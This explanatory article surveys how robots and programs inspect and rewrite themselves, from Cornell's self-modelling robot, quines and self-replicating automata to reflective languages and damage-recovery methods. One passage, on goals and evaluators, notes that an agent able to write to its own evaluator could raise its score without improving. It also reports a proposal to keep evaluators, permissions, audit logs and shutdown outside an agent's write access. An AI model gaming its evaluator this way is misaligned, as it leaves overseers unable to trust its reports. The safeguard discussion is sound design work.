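# Self-inspection and self-modification in autonomous systems: how much self-knowledge a system needs before it can rewrite itself

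## What it means for a system to inspect and rewrite itself

Self-inspection means that a machine or program obtains information about its own body, program, behaviour or weights (the numbers that determine what a neural network computes). Self-modification means that it makes a lasting change to its own body, program, weights or goals. The two often occur together. A robot with a broken leg works out what is left of its body and then changes how it walks. A coding agent, which is a language model with programming tools, reads its own source files and edits them. Researchers have discussed self-modifying machines since the 1940s, and they still disagree about how much a system must find out about itself first. Some build systems that model themselves before they change anything. Others let a system try changes and keep whatever scores well on a good test, without any account of why it works.

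*Resilient Machines* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot from Cornell University with eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint and two tilt sensors, but no record of how its limbs fitted together. The robot inferred its body plan and used it to work out a way of walking. When it lost the lower part of one leg, the old gait no longer suited its body, and it had no dedicated sensor for missing limbs. To move forward again, it had to infer the damage and replace its controller, the sequence of commands that drives the motors.

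### From observation to installation

The robot's recovery has five steps, and most self-modifying systems go through some version of them:

1. Observe. The robot moves its motors and records how its body tilts.
2. Model. A search program produces 15 candidate self-models, each of them a simulated body that would explain the readings so far. A self-model is a representation from which a system can predict its own behaviour, including its behaviour after a change.
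3. Propose. Starting from the most accurate candidate, the program generates possible gaits.
4. Test. The program runs each gait on the simulated body and scores it by how far forward the body travels.
5. Install. The best gait replaces the old one and drives the real motors.

The robot alternates between observing and modelling many times before the program proposes a gait. After each movement, the program looks for the next movement for which the candidate models' predictions differ most, because the result will best separate good models from bad ones. At this stage the robot made only 16 physical movements, while its computer ran about 250,000 simulations. Reducing the number of physical movements is the main argument for having a self-model. Bongard told Scientific American that recovering by trial and error alone would be too risky for a planetary rover, because it might damage itself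 further or fall off a cliff.

Software engineers arrived at a similar loop separately. In the early 2000s IBM promoted "autonomic computing", the idea that large computer installations should manage themselves, and its engineers described a controller that monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using a shared store of knowledge. A controller running a website, for example, might monitor response times, conclude that the servers are overloaded, plan to add one more, and start it. These four steps correspond to the robot's observing, modelling, proposing and installing, but the loop has no separate step for testing. The plan takes effect, and the next round of monitoring shows whether it helped. This is tolerable when the controller can switch the extra server off again, but much less so when a bad change disables the controller itself.

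That danger seldom arises in practice, because an autonomic controller usually changes the installation it manages and not its own program. Similarly, the Cornell robot changes its gait and its self-model, but it cannot change the search program that produces them. A component that the system cannot change is a fixed part.

### The four things a system can rewrite

A system may rewrite its body, its program, its weights, or the goals and tests by which it judges a change. How it accesses these parts varies considerably. It can have permission to inspect a part (read access) without permission to change it (write access), or the reverse.

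A robot inspects its body indirectly, by moving and sensing, because it has no stored record of which limbs remain after an accident. Changing the body requires physical means, such as material that can swell or parts that can detach, and is rare. *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* (2019) reported that no robot built up to then had altered its resting shape to recover from damage. It proposed reversing the Cornell method by keeping the old controller and deforming the body until that controller works again. Part of the motive was that self-modelling takes computation and may require a robot to stay still for longer than it safely can.

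A program is far easier to inspect and rewrite. Modern computers store instructions in the same way as data, so a program can open its own file, read every line exactly and write a new version. The mathematician Alan Turing saw this possibility before such computers were running. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk about a planned computer, Turing (1947) imagined "instruction tables", his term for programs, that could on occasion modify themselves. After some time, he said, the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" and still be doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps the ones the machine's users first wanted, but more efficiently. He compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master but added much more by his own work. He also cautioned that letting a machine alter its instructions "does not get us very far" by itself, though it provides a mechanism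 for learning from experience.

An agent built around a language model mostly inspects and rewrites its scaffold, the ordinary software that surrounds the model. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A person or a model can read all four, and changes to them are typically quick and easy to reverse.

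Weights are also readable in a narrow sense. A program can print all of them, but a reader can learn very little from billions of numbers about what the network will do. Developers usually change weights by training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts them to reduce the error on a set of examples. Ren and colleagues describe such updates as slower and more expensive than edits to the scaffold, with effects across the model's whole behaviour. Any particular effect is hard to foresee because the changes are so broad. Some models choose edits to their own weights.

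Goals are a difficult case because they determine which changes to the rest of the system count as good. Proposed changes are scored by an evaluator, which may be a test set, a fitness function, a reward signal or a person. A system can read an evaluator stored as a file, but not a person's judgement. If it can also write to the evaluator, it can raise its score without improving. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, therefore places the evaluator's policy outside the agent's write access, along with permissions, audit records, release signatures and the shutdown mechanism. The agent can read its permissions but not change them. Yang also ranks the changeable components by typical risk, from memory (low to moderate) through weights (high) to the procedure that generates future improvements ("high-very high"). The ranking is plausible but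 not based on measurements, since this is a position paper by a company researcher and reports no implementation.

### Three kinds of self-knowledge

The word "self-knowledge" covers three things that a machine can have separately. A self-description is a stored or readable copy of what the system consists of. A self-model lets the system predict what it will do. The third is knowing whether a change is an improvement, which requires comparing the system with its successor, the version that exists after the change. Variations on the walking robot show how the three differ.

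If the robot had a complete parts list and a copy of its own control program, but no simulator and no way to measure its progress, it would have only a self-description. It could print out every joint and instruction, or give them to a workshop to build a duplicate, but it could not predict where a new gait would take it. A similar case arose in software in the early 1980s with EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. EURISKO stored its own problem-solving rules in a form that it could read and rewrite, but a person supplied most of the judgement. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed the rules that led nowhere.

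A self-model might predict the effects of a system's actions without listing its parts. Bongard and colleagues used explicit simulated bodies as self-models, so their robot held a rough description of its limbs, but they noted that an artificial neural network could replace the simulation. Such a network might predict the tilt that follows from a motor command without containing anything a reader could identify as a leg. The researchers preferred explicit simulation partly because they could check it by looking at it, which is harder with a network. The robot could not determine whether its current models had captured its body correctly, so it had to rely on how closely the candidate models agreed. Across 30 runs, disagreement among the candidates correlated moderately with their error (0.425).

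The Cornell robot was weakest at judging whether it had improved. Its sensors measured joint angles and tilt but not distance, so when it installed a new gait, it had only its self-model's prediction that the gait would move it forward. The researchers measured how far it actually went. They found a clear forward trend, which random movements did not produce, but the actual distances differed from the predicted ones. A wrong self-model could have scored a useless gait highly, and the robot would have had no way to detect the mistake.

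By contrast, the six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) can estimate its own walking speed using a depth camera but cannot diagnose damage. When its speed drops, it tries a gait, measures the result and picks another until one performs well enough. With damaged or missing legs, it typically found a usable gait in about a minute, after about eight trials. In its purest form, this third kind of knowledge requires only a way to measure performance and the ability to try alternatives, without a parts list or a predictor.

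Cully and colleagues' robot still relies on prior knowledge of its body, however. It chooses which gaits to try from a map of roughly 13,000, which the researchers computed beforehand by simulating millions of behaviours on an intact robot. The map is a kind of self-model, out of date once the robot is injured but still good enough to suggest where to look. When the researchers removed it and had a standard optimisation method search the full set of gait settings directly, the method found no working controller. A good test therefore replaced the diagnosis of the damage, but not all prior knowledge of the body. Much of the apparent conflict between the two robots' results comes from differences in when that knowledge is added and who adds it.

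### Learning and self-modification

Nearly every modern AI system changes as it learns, but whether this counts as self-modification is disputed. Turing drew no line between learning and self-modification. In a 1948 report, he suggested networks of simple components that a teacher could train to perform a desired function, and what he called "genetical or evolutionary search". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* presents both as proposals for systems that could be said to modify their own programs. On that usage, any neural network in training would count as self-modifying.

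Ren and colleagues take two positions. In their history of the subject they deny that learning under a fixed rule is self-improvement. The perceptron, an early neural network, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s both got better with feedback, but their learning algorithms never changed, and so the survey classes them as advanced learning systems. True self-improvement, on this account, requires a system to inspect and rewrite its own operating logic or its way of learning. The formal definition later in the same survey is much more permissive. It represents an agent at time $t$ as a pair,

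$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold. Self-improvement is then an operator $U$ that produces the next version of the pair:

$$A_{t+1} = U\big(A_{1:t},\ E(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t};\ \Sigma_t,\ C_t)\big).$$

$\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t}$ is the agent's behaviour, which depends on both its weights and its scaffold, and $C_t$ is the set of tasks it faces. The inner part, $E$, comes first. It runs the agent on those tasks and yields a learning signal, such as a record of its attempts, a critique of them or a proposed edit. $U$ then uses that signal and the history of earlier versions, $A_{1:t}$, to make a lasting change. The history allows a return to an earlier version if the new one turns out worse.

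Suppose an agent that handles refunds keeps failing because its prompt omits a rule. $E$ produces a log of the failures and a suggested correction. $U$ can then either write the missing rule into the prompt, which changes only the scaffold, or use the corrected cases as training examples, which changes only the weights. Both count as self-improvement under the definition because the agent's own activity generated the signal, even if a fixed optimisation procedure outside the agent carries out the training.

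This definition requires very little self-knowledge. The scaffold is an input to $E$ so that the agent can examine its own prompts and tools, but the weights affect the signal only through the behaviour they produce, and the agent never has to read them or predict what an update will do. Despite the name, the formula does not require any improvement, since no term in it compares the successor with its predecessor. Yang's acceptance rule adds that comparison. A new version must beat the old one by a set margin on held-out problems, which the system cannot see while it makes the change, and must also reach a minimum safety score. Yang also reserves the word "recursive" for cases in which an accepted change alters the procedure that produces later changes, which excludes an agent that runs the same reflection prompt a thousand times.

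One fairly firm requirement of the definition is that the change must last. Ren and colleagues separate the pair $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$ from temporary working state, such as the contents of the current conversation, which the agent usually discards when the task ends. A more recent four-legged robot adapts only in this temporary way. Its controller, described in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), uses the last stretch of sensor data to choose the next movement. The developers trained the controller in advance on simulated bodies with different limbs missing, and in three kinds of damage that it had not met before, it moved the physical robot further forward than the original controller did. The robot adapts to the loss of a limb without changing its weights. If it saved that sensor history and loaded it again at the next start, the adaptation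 would become a change to its memory and, by Ren and colleagues' reasoning, to the robot itself.

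## Holding a complete description of oneself

A system can contain a complete description of itself. A program can't do this by storing a full copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. But three lines of code are enough for a program to print its own text exactly, without opening its own file or taking any input. Programmers call such a program a quine.

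### A program that prints itself

This quine is in Python, a widely used programming language:

```
data = ['print("data =", data)', 'for line in data: print(line)']
print("data =", data)
for line in data: print(line)
```

Line 1 stores copies of lines 2 and 3 as two pieces of text in a list named `data`. Line 2 prints `data =` and then the list. Python displays a list with its brackets and quotation marks, so the output is identical to line 1. Line 3 prints each piece as plain text, without quotation marks, which reproduces lines 2 and 3.

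A program can store its own text without an infinite regress if the list that holds the text leaves out the line that defines the list. The program reconstructs that line by displaying the list itself, and it prints the list's contents as the remaining lines. The web page *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot that avoids the regress another way, by using a mirror to copy its own program onto a board. The copy is outside the robot, so it does not have to include a copy of itself.

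In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a far more general result, the recursion theorem. Suppose that every program has a number, and let $\varphi_e$ be the function that program number $e$ computes. For any computable function $Q$ with two inputs, there is a program $p$ such that, for every $y$,

$$\varphi_p(y) \simeq Q(p, y).$$

The sign $\simeq$ means that both sides give the same result or neither gives a result. In plain words, if a computer can carry out some task on a program's text, then some program carries out that task on its own text. If $Q$ returns its first input, $p$ is a quine. If $Q$ counts characters, $p$ outputs its own length. If $Q$ applies the edit $y$ to the text it receives, $p$ outputs an edited version of itself.

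The proof uses one routine tool, a function $s(e, x)$ that takes a two-input program $e$ and returns a one-input program with $x$ already filled in as the first input. Let $n$ be the program that, given $x$ and $y$, computes $Q(s(x,x), y)$, and let $p = s(n, n)$. Running $p$ on $y$ then means running $n$ on the inputs $n$ and $y$:

$$\varphi_p(y) \simeq \varphi_n(n, y) \simeq Q(s(n,n), y) = Q(p, y).$$

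The program $n$ appears twice in $s(n,n)$, once as the program to run and once as the data it runs on. The quine makes the same double use of its list.

Hartley Rogers proved in a closely related theorem that any computable procedure that turns each program into another leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. No such procedure can therefore improve every program.

### Machines that build copies of themselves

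In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann used a description twice in the same way when he was designing a machine that could copy itself. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, he wanted the machines to do other useful work as well as reproduce, and their tasks to be able to become more complex through evolution. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes two versions, one that handles physical parts and one that exists on a grid. In the grid version, each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states covering part of the grid.

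The design has a constructor, which can build whatever a description specifies, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, which operates the other two. A passive description of all three is attached to them. The controller first has the constructor follow the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the description without interpreting it and attach the duplicate to the new machine. Like the list in the quine, the description does not have to describe itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares this with living cells, which interpret DNA to build their molecular machinery and read it again to copy it.

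The constructor builds the offspring from the description, and the copier passes the description on, so a change to it alters the offspring and later generations. Offspring do not inherit changes made only to the parent's body.

Von Neumann's machine cannot work out its own description by inspecting itself. Freitas and Merkle explain that a machine in his grid cannot extend an inspection arm into another machine and identify all its states. The design therefore depends on someone supplying a complete and correct description before the first machine starts. It also depends on the machine's body still matching that description, because nothing in the design compares the two.

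*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also describes a compromise by the theorists Lee and Thatcher. Their machine has circuits that produce a description of the rest of the machine. These circuits are so simple that the machine can infer their structure from their output.

In the 1970s Richard Laing did away with the stored description altogether. His machines exist in an abstract system of strings of components that can move and act on one another. Each machine has a built-in routine for making inspection equipment, but no plan of itself. Freitas and Merkle set out how one of them reproduces:

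1. The machine builds temporary helpers: an analyser, an inferrer, a second constructor and a second destroyer.
2. The analyser moves over the original machine and identifies its components.
3. Using these findings, the inferrer directs the second constructor to build an emitter, which writes out a description of the original.
4. The two destroyers remove the emitter and then the other helpers.
5. The original's own constructor follows the description and builds a duplicate. The original destroyer then removes the description.

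Laing's doctoral dissertation, *Automation self-reference* (1977), presented a machine as a counterexample to one of von Neumann's conjectures. It also confirmed Burks's conjecture that a machine can obtain its complete structural description by self-inspection and store, in only part of itself, enough information to recover that description.

Laing's machine copies the parent's current structure, so the offspring inherits any useful parts the parent has gained since it was built, along with any damage. This requires an analyser that can recognise every type of component and reach all of them without taking the machine apart. The machine's structure must also stay the same throughout the inspection, or the description will not match the machine as it was at any one moment. Freitas and Merkle quote an objection from a critic named Friedman, who considered self-inspection practical for a machine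 that consists entirely of information or of labelled parts, but could not see how sensors would reach the interior of a machine built from vast numbers of molecules.

Suthakorn and Chirikjian, whose work Freitas and Merkle also describe, showed that the idea can work with physical parts. They built a transistor circuit from LEGO-based components that stored no instructions for its own construction. The circuit received observations of how its parts were arranged and turned them into assembly commands for a larger robotic system, which built a replica of the circuit. The robotic system did not copy itself.

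### A description connected to the running program

A quine prints an accurate copy of its own source code, but editing that copy does not change the program. The copy also omits the program's state during a run, such as the current values of variables. A system that rewrites itself while running needs a description that stays up to date and that it can edit to change itself.

In *Computational reflection*, Maes calls this link causal connection and illustrates it with a program that controls a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system represents itself in the same way. An early example she gives is a rule in the medical program MYCIN. If it is not known whether any factors interfere with a patient's bleeding, the rule concludes that there are none. The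 rule's condition is about what the program has established so far, and its conclusion changes what the program does next.

*Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (Smith, 1984) describes 3-Lisp, a programming language built around the causal link between a system and its description of itself. 3-Lisp is a version of Lisp, a language popular in early AI research, in which programs have the same form as the lists they process. Programmers had long been able to write a Lisp interpreter, the program that carries out other programs' instructions, in Lisp itself. Such an interpreter fully describes how Lisp programs run, but Smith pointed out that it has no causal connection to the interpreter running it. If the underlying interpreter gives a variable a value, the one written in Lisp cannot look it up.

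An interpreter tracks two things that do not appear in the program's text. The environment records what each name currently stands for. The continuation is the work that remains after the current step. While the interpreter is computing the product in 2 + (3 × 4), for example, the continuation is to add 2 to the result. In 3-Lisp, a programmer can define a reflective procedure, which runs one level up, as if it were part of the interpreter. It receives the arguments of the call, the environment and the continuation in a form it can read and change.

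One of Smith's examples, `QUIT`, ends the whole computation by discarding the continuation and returning a message. Another, `BOUND`, checks the environment to see whether a variable has a value. Programmers can also write their own version of `IF`, the instruction that chooses between two courses of action, which is fixed in most languages. The environment and continuation are accurate because the interpreter is using them. If a reflective procedure passes on different ones, the rest of the program runs with those.

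Running one level up also keeps the procedure from interfering with the code it examines. Smith noted that ordinary debugging tools have to take care to avoid their own working records, because they share them with the program under inspection. But a reflective procedure also needs an interpreter, which needs another above it, and so on, creating an infinite tower of interpreters. Smith argued that a finite machine can reproduce the tower's behaviour because all but a finite number of its levels contain only a finite amount of information. A working implementation took about 50 lines of 2-Lisp, the language's non-reflective predecessor.

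The designer of a reflective language still decides what a program can reach. Smith exposed the environment and the continuation, but if a designer leaves out the continuation, programs cannot change the order of their own steps. Some machinery stays hidden whatever the designer chooses. A 3-Lisp program cannot refer to the underlying activity that runs the whole tower. According to Maes, every reflective system has a kernel that it cannot represent and modify, because there are limits to how far a system can change itself and still run. Even the quine, which copies its own text perfectly, contains no description of the Python interpreter or the processor.

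### Languages for self-programming

Causal connection lets a program change itself, but it does not indicate which change to make. For that, the system needs some account of what its parts do. Nivel and Thórisson, in *Self-Programming*, a 2009 conference paper, require three properties of a language in which a system can program itself:

- Low complexity. The language should consist of a few simple elements, so that a program can analyse and generate code easily.
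- High expressivity. Short programs in it must still be able to represent complicated behaviour.
- Runtime reflectivity. The system must receive data about its own execution while it runs, including what each process cost, whether it succeeded and which program produced a given piece of code.

Nivel and Thórisson object that mainstream programming languages lack explicit operational semantics, a machine-readable account of what each instruction does. A program would have to analyse machine-level instructions against a formal model of the hardware, operating system and software libraries to infer the purpose of a piece of code, and no such model exists. For the same reason, Nivel and Thórisson doubt that a self-rewriting system can rely on mathematical proof, and they propose that it learn about its components by experiment.

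Language models have since weakened the argument against ordinary programming languages. Coding agents edit Python successfully because their models have learned from human-written code what Python instructions usually do. But that knowledge is fallible, and it is not the kind of explicit semantics Nivel and Thórisson wanted.

In *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) argue for small components, because a large one hides complicated internal structure and is harder for a system to model. Their own system, Ikon Flux, builds programs out of 64-byte fragments. Each program specifies the pattern of data it responds to and the code it will produce, in a form other programs can read. The executive, which runs everything, adds records of what has run and the resources it used.

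In 2005 an Ikon Flux system called Loki controlled stage machinery for a play in Paris. It contained about 300,000 objects on average and ran for a total of 20 days, adjusting to the actors and to changes in the script. Nivel and Thórisson had no time or money for a formal evaluation, so Loki's reliability does not show how much of its performance depended on rewriting its own code. They kept a significant part of the initial program fixed, including the internal drives that defined its goals.

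### Why the text does not reveal the behaviour

A system with a complete copy of its program and a precise account of every instruction still has no general method for working out everything about its own behaviour. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. "Never issues a refund larger than the original payment" is a semantic property, while "contains fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. The theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can read an arbitrary program's text and always decide correctly whether that program has the property. In symbols, if $C$ is a set containing some but not all computable functions, no program decides for every $e$ whether $\varphi_e$, the function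 computed by program $e$, belongs to $C$. Computable functions here include those that give no result for some inputs.

The proof follows quickly from the recursion theorem. Suppose that a checker $D$ could decide the property. Choose a program $a$ that has the property and a program $b$ that lacks it. By the recursion theorem, there is a program $p$ that obtains its own text, runs $D$ on it and then does the opposite of what $D$ predicts:

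$$\varphi_p(y) \simeq \begin{cases} \varphi_b(y) & \text{if } D(p) = \text{yes} \\ \varphi_a(y) & \text{if } D(p) = \text{no.} \end{cases}$$

If $D$ returns "yes", $p$ behaves like $b$ and lacks the property. If $D$ returns "no", $p$ behaves like $a$ and has it. $D$ is wrong in both cases, so no such checker exists. The proof works because programs can obtain their own text.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but particular programs can be easy to understand. Anyone can see that the three-line quine prints three lines and stops, and a proof can establish facts about a particular successor. But when a system must judge whatever candidates its search produces, its checker can be reliable only if it sometimes returns "unknown". A cautious system that rejects every unknown case will lose some good changes.

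Running the program provides only some of the missing information. To find out whether a program outputs 7 when given 3, a system can run it and wait. If the program stops, the answer is clear. If it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never. Even a program that has stopped quickly and given the right answer on a million inputs may fail on the next one.

### What remains decidable

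A system can always settle questions about the text itself, such as whether it contains a certain instruction, and any question about behaviour within a fixed time. To learn whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input, the system can run it for 1,000 steps. It can also settle this for all inputs, because a program that reads one symbol per step can read only the first 1,000 symbols, which leaves a finite number of cases to try.

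Real computers have finite memory, so in principle their behaviour is decidable too. A machine with $n$ bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, has at most $2^n$ states. If it receives no outside input and is still running after $2^n$ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop for ever. Simulating it for $2^n$ steps therefore settles whether it halts, but this is practical only for tiny machines. For a machine with 125 bytes of memory, or 1,000 bits, the number of possible states has 302 digits. The simulation also needs room for the machine's entire memory and a counter of the same size, so a system cannot use this method on a full copy of itself without extra memory.

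Designers can also restrict the language so that every program eventually stops, by requiring each loop's number of repetitions to be fixed before the loop starts and allowing no other way to repeat steps. Some questions remain undecidable even then, including whether two such programs always give the same output. The restriction also means that no program in the language can interpret the whole language. If one could, another program could use it to run each program on that program's own number and add 1 to the result. The new program would then differ from every program in the language, including itself. 3-Lisp's tower depends on an interpreter written in the language it interprets, so it is impossible in such a language. The recursion theorem still holds, so a program can have a complete copy of its own text even though it cannot run every program that it might write.

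## Monitoring one's own body and condition with sensors

A robot can store a perfect copy of its own program and still have no record that one of its legs has snapped. It usually has to infer such damage from indirect sensor readings. To work out the length of a leg from the angle measured by a tilt sensor, for example, the robot needs several possible explanations of the reading and a way to choose among them.

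### Choosing the most informative movement

The four-legged Cornell robot had to infer its body plan from two tilt sensors, because its joint sensors only confirmed that the motors had reached the angles the program commanded. A search program produced the candidate self-models by making random changes to simulated bodies and keeping those whose tilt came closest to the real readings. A candidate could be any flat arrangement of eight limbs, joined in chains or branching trees.

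A single sensor reading can fit many different models of the body. After an arbitrary first movement, the program therefore chose each test movement because the candidate models predicted different readings for it. It then revised the models to fit all the readings so far.

A simplified example shows why the choice of movement matters. Suppose a robot lies flat on a body 40 cm wide, with one leg on each side that can push straight down. In model A both legs are intact, and a full push raises that side of the body by 10 cm. In model B the right leg has lost its lower half and raises its side by only 5 cm. Raising one edge of the body by $h$ centimetres tilts it by the angle whose sine is $h/40$. The robot can choose among three test actions:

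| Test action | Tilt in model A | Tilt in model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full push with the left leg | 14.5° | 14.5° | 0° |
| Half push with the right leg | 7.2° | 3.6° | 3.6° |
| Full push with the right leg | 14.5° | 7.2° | 7.3° |

Suppose also that the tilt sensor can be wrong by up to 3°. If the robot makes a half push with the right leg and the sensor reads 5°, either model could be correct. After a full push with the right leg, no reading is compatible with both. A full push with the left leg also tips the body a long way, but it can't show which model is correct because both predict the same tilt for that leg.

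To find out how much this way of choosing contributed, the Cornell researchers compared it with two versions in which the robot moved at random. All three versions used 16 movements and a similar amount of computing. The researchers ran each version 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it:

| How the robot chose its movements | Runs that found the correct limb arrangement | Average model error before damage | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
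|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with all modelling at the end | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| At random, with modelling after each movement | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
| By disagreement among the candidates | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |

Modelling after each random movement made little difference, so most of the gain came from choosing the movements well. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the program's estimate was off by about 2 cm, which was close enough for it to design a gait that moved the robot forward.

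Even the best version found the correct arrangement in fewer than half of its runs. The researchers designed the gait using the model from the run whose candidates agreed most closely, and they started every run after the damage from that model. The robot could select the model itself, since it can measure the agreement, but 30 runs would take 480 movements instead of the 16 needed for one.

### Self-models learned from cameras

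Tilt reveals little about a body, and later self-models use video. For *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson placed one camera a metre from a robot arm with four joints. The arm moved through its range of positions in 9° steps, and the camera took a picture at each. The researchers used 10,000 of these pictures, paired with the joint angles, to train and tune a neural network that predicts the arm's shape.

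Given a point in space and a set of joint angles, the network estimates whether the arm occupies that point and whether the camera can see it there. A program evaluates the network at 64 points along the line of sight through each pixel and combines the results into a predicted silhouette. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predicted silhouette closer to the real one. Using the finished model, the arm traced a spiral and moved around obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied.

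For the damage test, the researchers replaced one link of the arm with a bent one. The predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera's pictures, which revealed that the body had changed. The researchers then retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new pictures, and its predictions moved back towards the arm's real shape. They measured how well the predictions recovered but did not measure how well the bent arm could do a task.

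Hu and colleagues' program contains the rotation axes of the first two joints, so their claim that the method needs no prior knowledge of how the joints move is only partly true. They also painted the arm black and blue and placed it against a plain background so that a colour filter could pick it out.

The camera in that experiment stood outside the robot. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) used a first-person camera instead in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*. Their 12-joint robot learned to predict its own movements without any information about its shape. It could carry out basic walking tasks, detect damaged components and adapt its behaviour.

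Soft robots are harder to model because they bend everywhere, not just at joints, and often have no sensors inside them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, developed a method for such bodies, the Neural Jacobian Field. Its central equation predicts how any point on the robot will move:

$$\delta x = J(x, I)\,\delta u.$$

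Here $\delta u$ is a small change in the commands to the motors or air valves, $\delta x$ is the resulting movement of the point $x$, and $I$ is the current camera image. $J$ is a table of numbers that a neural network computes from the image. Each column corresponds to one motor or valve and gives the direction and distance the point moves when that command changes by one unit. If one unit of extra pressure in a valve moves a fingertip 2 mm to the left, moving it 6 mm to the left takes three units.

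To train the network, the researchers sent each robot random commands for two to three hours while 12 cameras filmed it. The network learned which command moves which part of the body without anyone labelling the parts. After training, one camera was enough to control the robot. About 12 times a second, the controller can take a new image, compare the robot's position with the desired one and calculate the next command.

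The same method learned to control a 3D-printed hand driven by air pressure, a rigid commercial hand with 16 joints, a soft wrist-like platform and a $270 educational arm with a lot of play in its joints. In the rigid hand, joint errors stayed below 3° and fingertip errors below 4 mm. The educational arm drew a square in the air with an average error below 6 mm, although the training data contained no such movement.

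Li and colleagues also glued a rod carrying 350 g of weights to the soft platform, which made it tilt visibly at rest. Without retraining, the platform still completed its rotation and ended 7.3 mm from the target. The learned model did not include the load, but each new image showed the remaining distance, so the controller could keep correcting. Frequent measurement can therefore make up for some errors in a self-model. But a load is a milder change than a broken part, and correction cannot help if a command no longer moves anything.

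### Recovery without diagnosis

Cully and colleagues use a six-legged robot that recovers from damage by trying out gaits instead of diagnosing the fault. They object to diagnosis because the necessary sensors are expensive and engineers cannot foresee every fault. A robot that relies on diagnosis can fail because it reaches the wrong diagnosis or because it has no suitable plan for the right one.

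The robot relies instead on its precomputed map of gaits. The map has six dimensions, one for the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Each share can take five values, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. The MAP-Elites search algorithm looked for the fastest gait for each combination and found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

After each trial on the damaged robot, a statistical model called a Gaussian process revises the predicted speed of the gait just tried and of similar ones. If a gait that relies heavily on the left middle leg fails, the predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg fall too, so the robot does not have to try them all. The robot chooses its next gait by considering both the predicted speed and the uncertainty of that prediction. The search stops when a gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed the map still predicts.

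The researchers tested the robot with one leg shortened by half, one leg unpowered, one leg missing and two legs missing. With a standard hand-designed gait, the robot moved at 0.24 metres per second when intact and at 0.03 to 0.05 when damaged. The gaits that the robot found reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24. The method also worked on an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. With 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, the arm usually found a way to get the ball into the bin in less than 30 seconds.

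The robot does not need a diagnosis because the map already holds several kinds of knowledge about its body. The simulator supplies the shape of the intact robot and the physics of walking. The predicted speeds indicate which of thousands of gaits are worth trying, and the six dimensions determine which gaits count as similar. The choice of dimensions made little difference to the results, even when the researchers picked six at random from 63 possibilities.

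After the robot had lost its left middle leg and adapted, some of the best remaining gaits in its map were those that used that leg least. A person can therefore guess from the revised map which leg is missing, though the robot needs only the speeds to choose a gait.

The method also requires a body with some redundancy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a closely related method that assumes some good behaviours of the intact robot will still work after damage. This assumption holds mainly for complex robots, such as humanoids and robots with many legs. A map of old behaviours does not help a simple machine that has lost its only way to move.

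The Cornell researchers argued for self-models partly because trial and error needed hundreds or thousands of physical tests. Cully and colleagues' robot needs so few tests that this argument is weaker than it was in 2006, at least for a robot whose design is known in advance. A self-model can still be used for a new task, such as reaching around an obstacle, whereas a map of walking speeds is useful only for walking. The methods can also be combined. Cully and colleagues note that a robot could build its map in a simulator it had discovered automatically.

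### Diagnosis from a designer's model

A spacecraft has less room for trial and error than a laboratory robot, but its engineers know its design. In May 1999, NASA tested Remote Agent, software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of a week. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes Remote Agent's diagnostic program, Livingstone, which used an engineers' model of the spacecraft's components and their connections.

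The model lists the possible modes of each component and what each mode implies for the sensor readings. A thruster valve can be working normally, stuck closed or in an unknown state. Suppose the software commands a switch to turn off, but a sensor still measures a current of 0.3 amps. Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of modes that fits the commands and the readings, and infers that the switch is still on. It then uses the same model to find the least demanding action that would produce the desired state, such as sending the command again.

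Livingstone sorts readings into broad categories such as high, low and nominal, so its conclusions do not depend on precise numbers. Its diagnosis needs to be only as detailed as the choice of repair requires. In one test scenario, Livingstone could infer from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two thruster valves had stuck, but not which one. It could still recommend a different control mode, because that would reduce the problem in either case.

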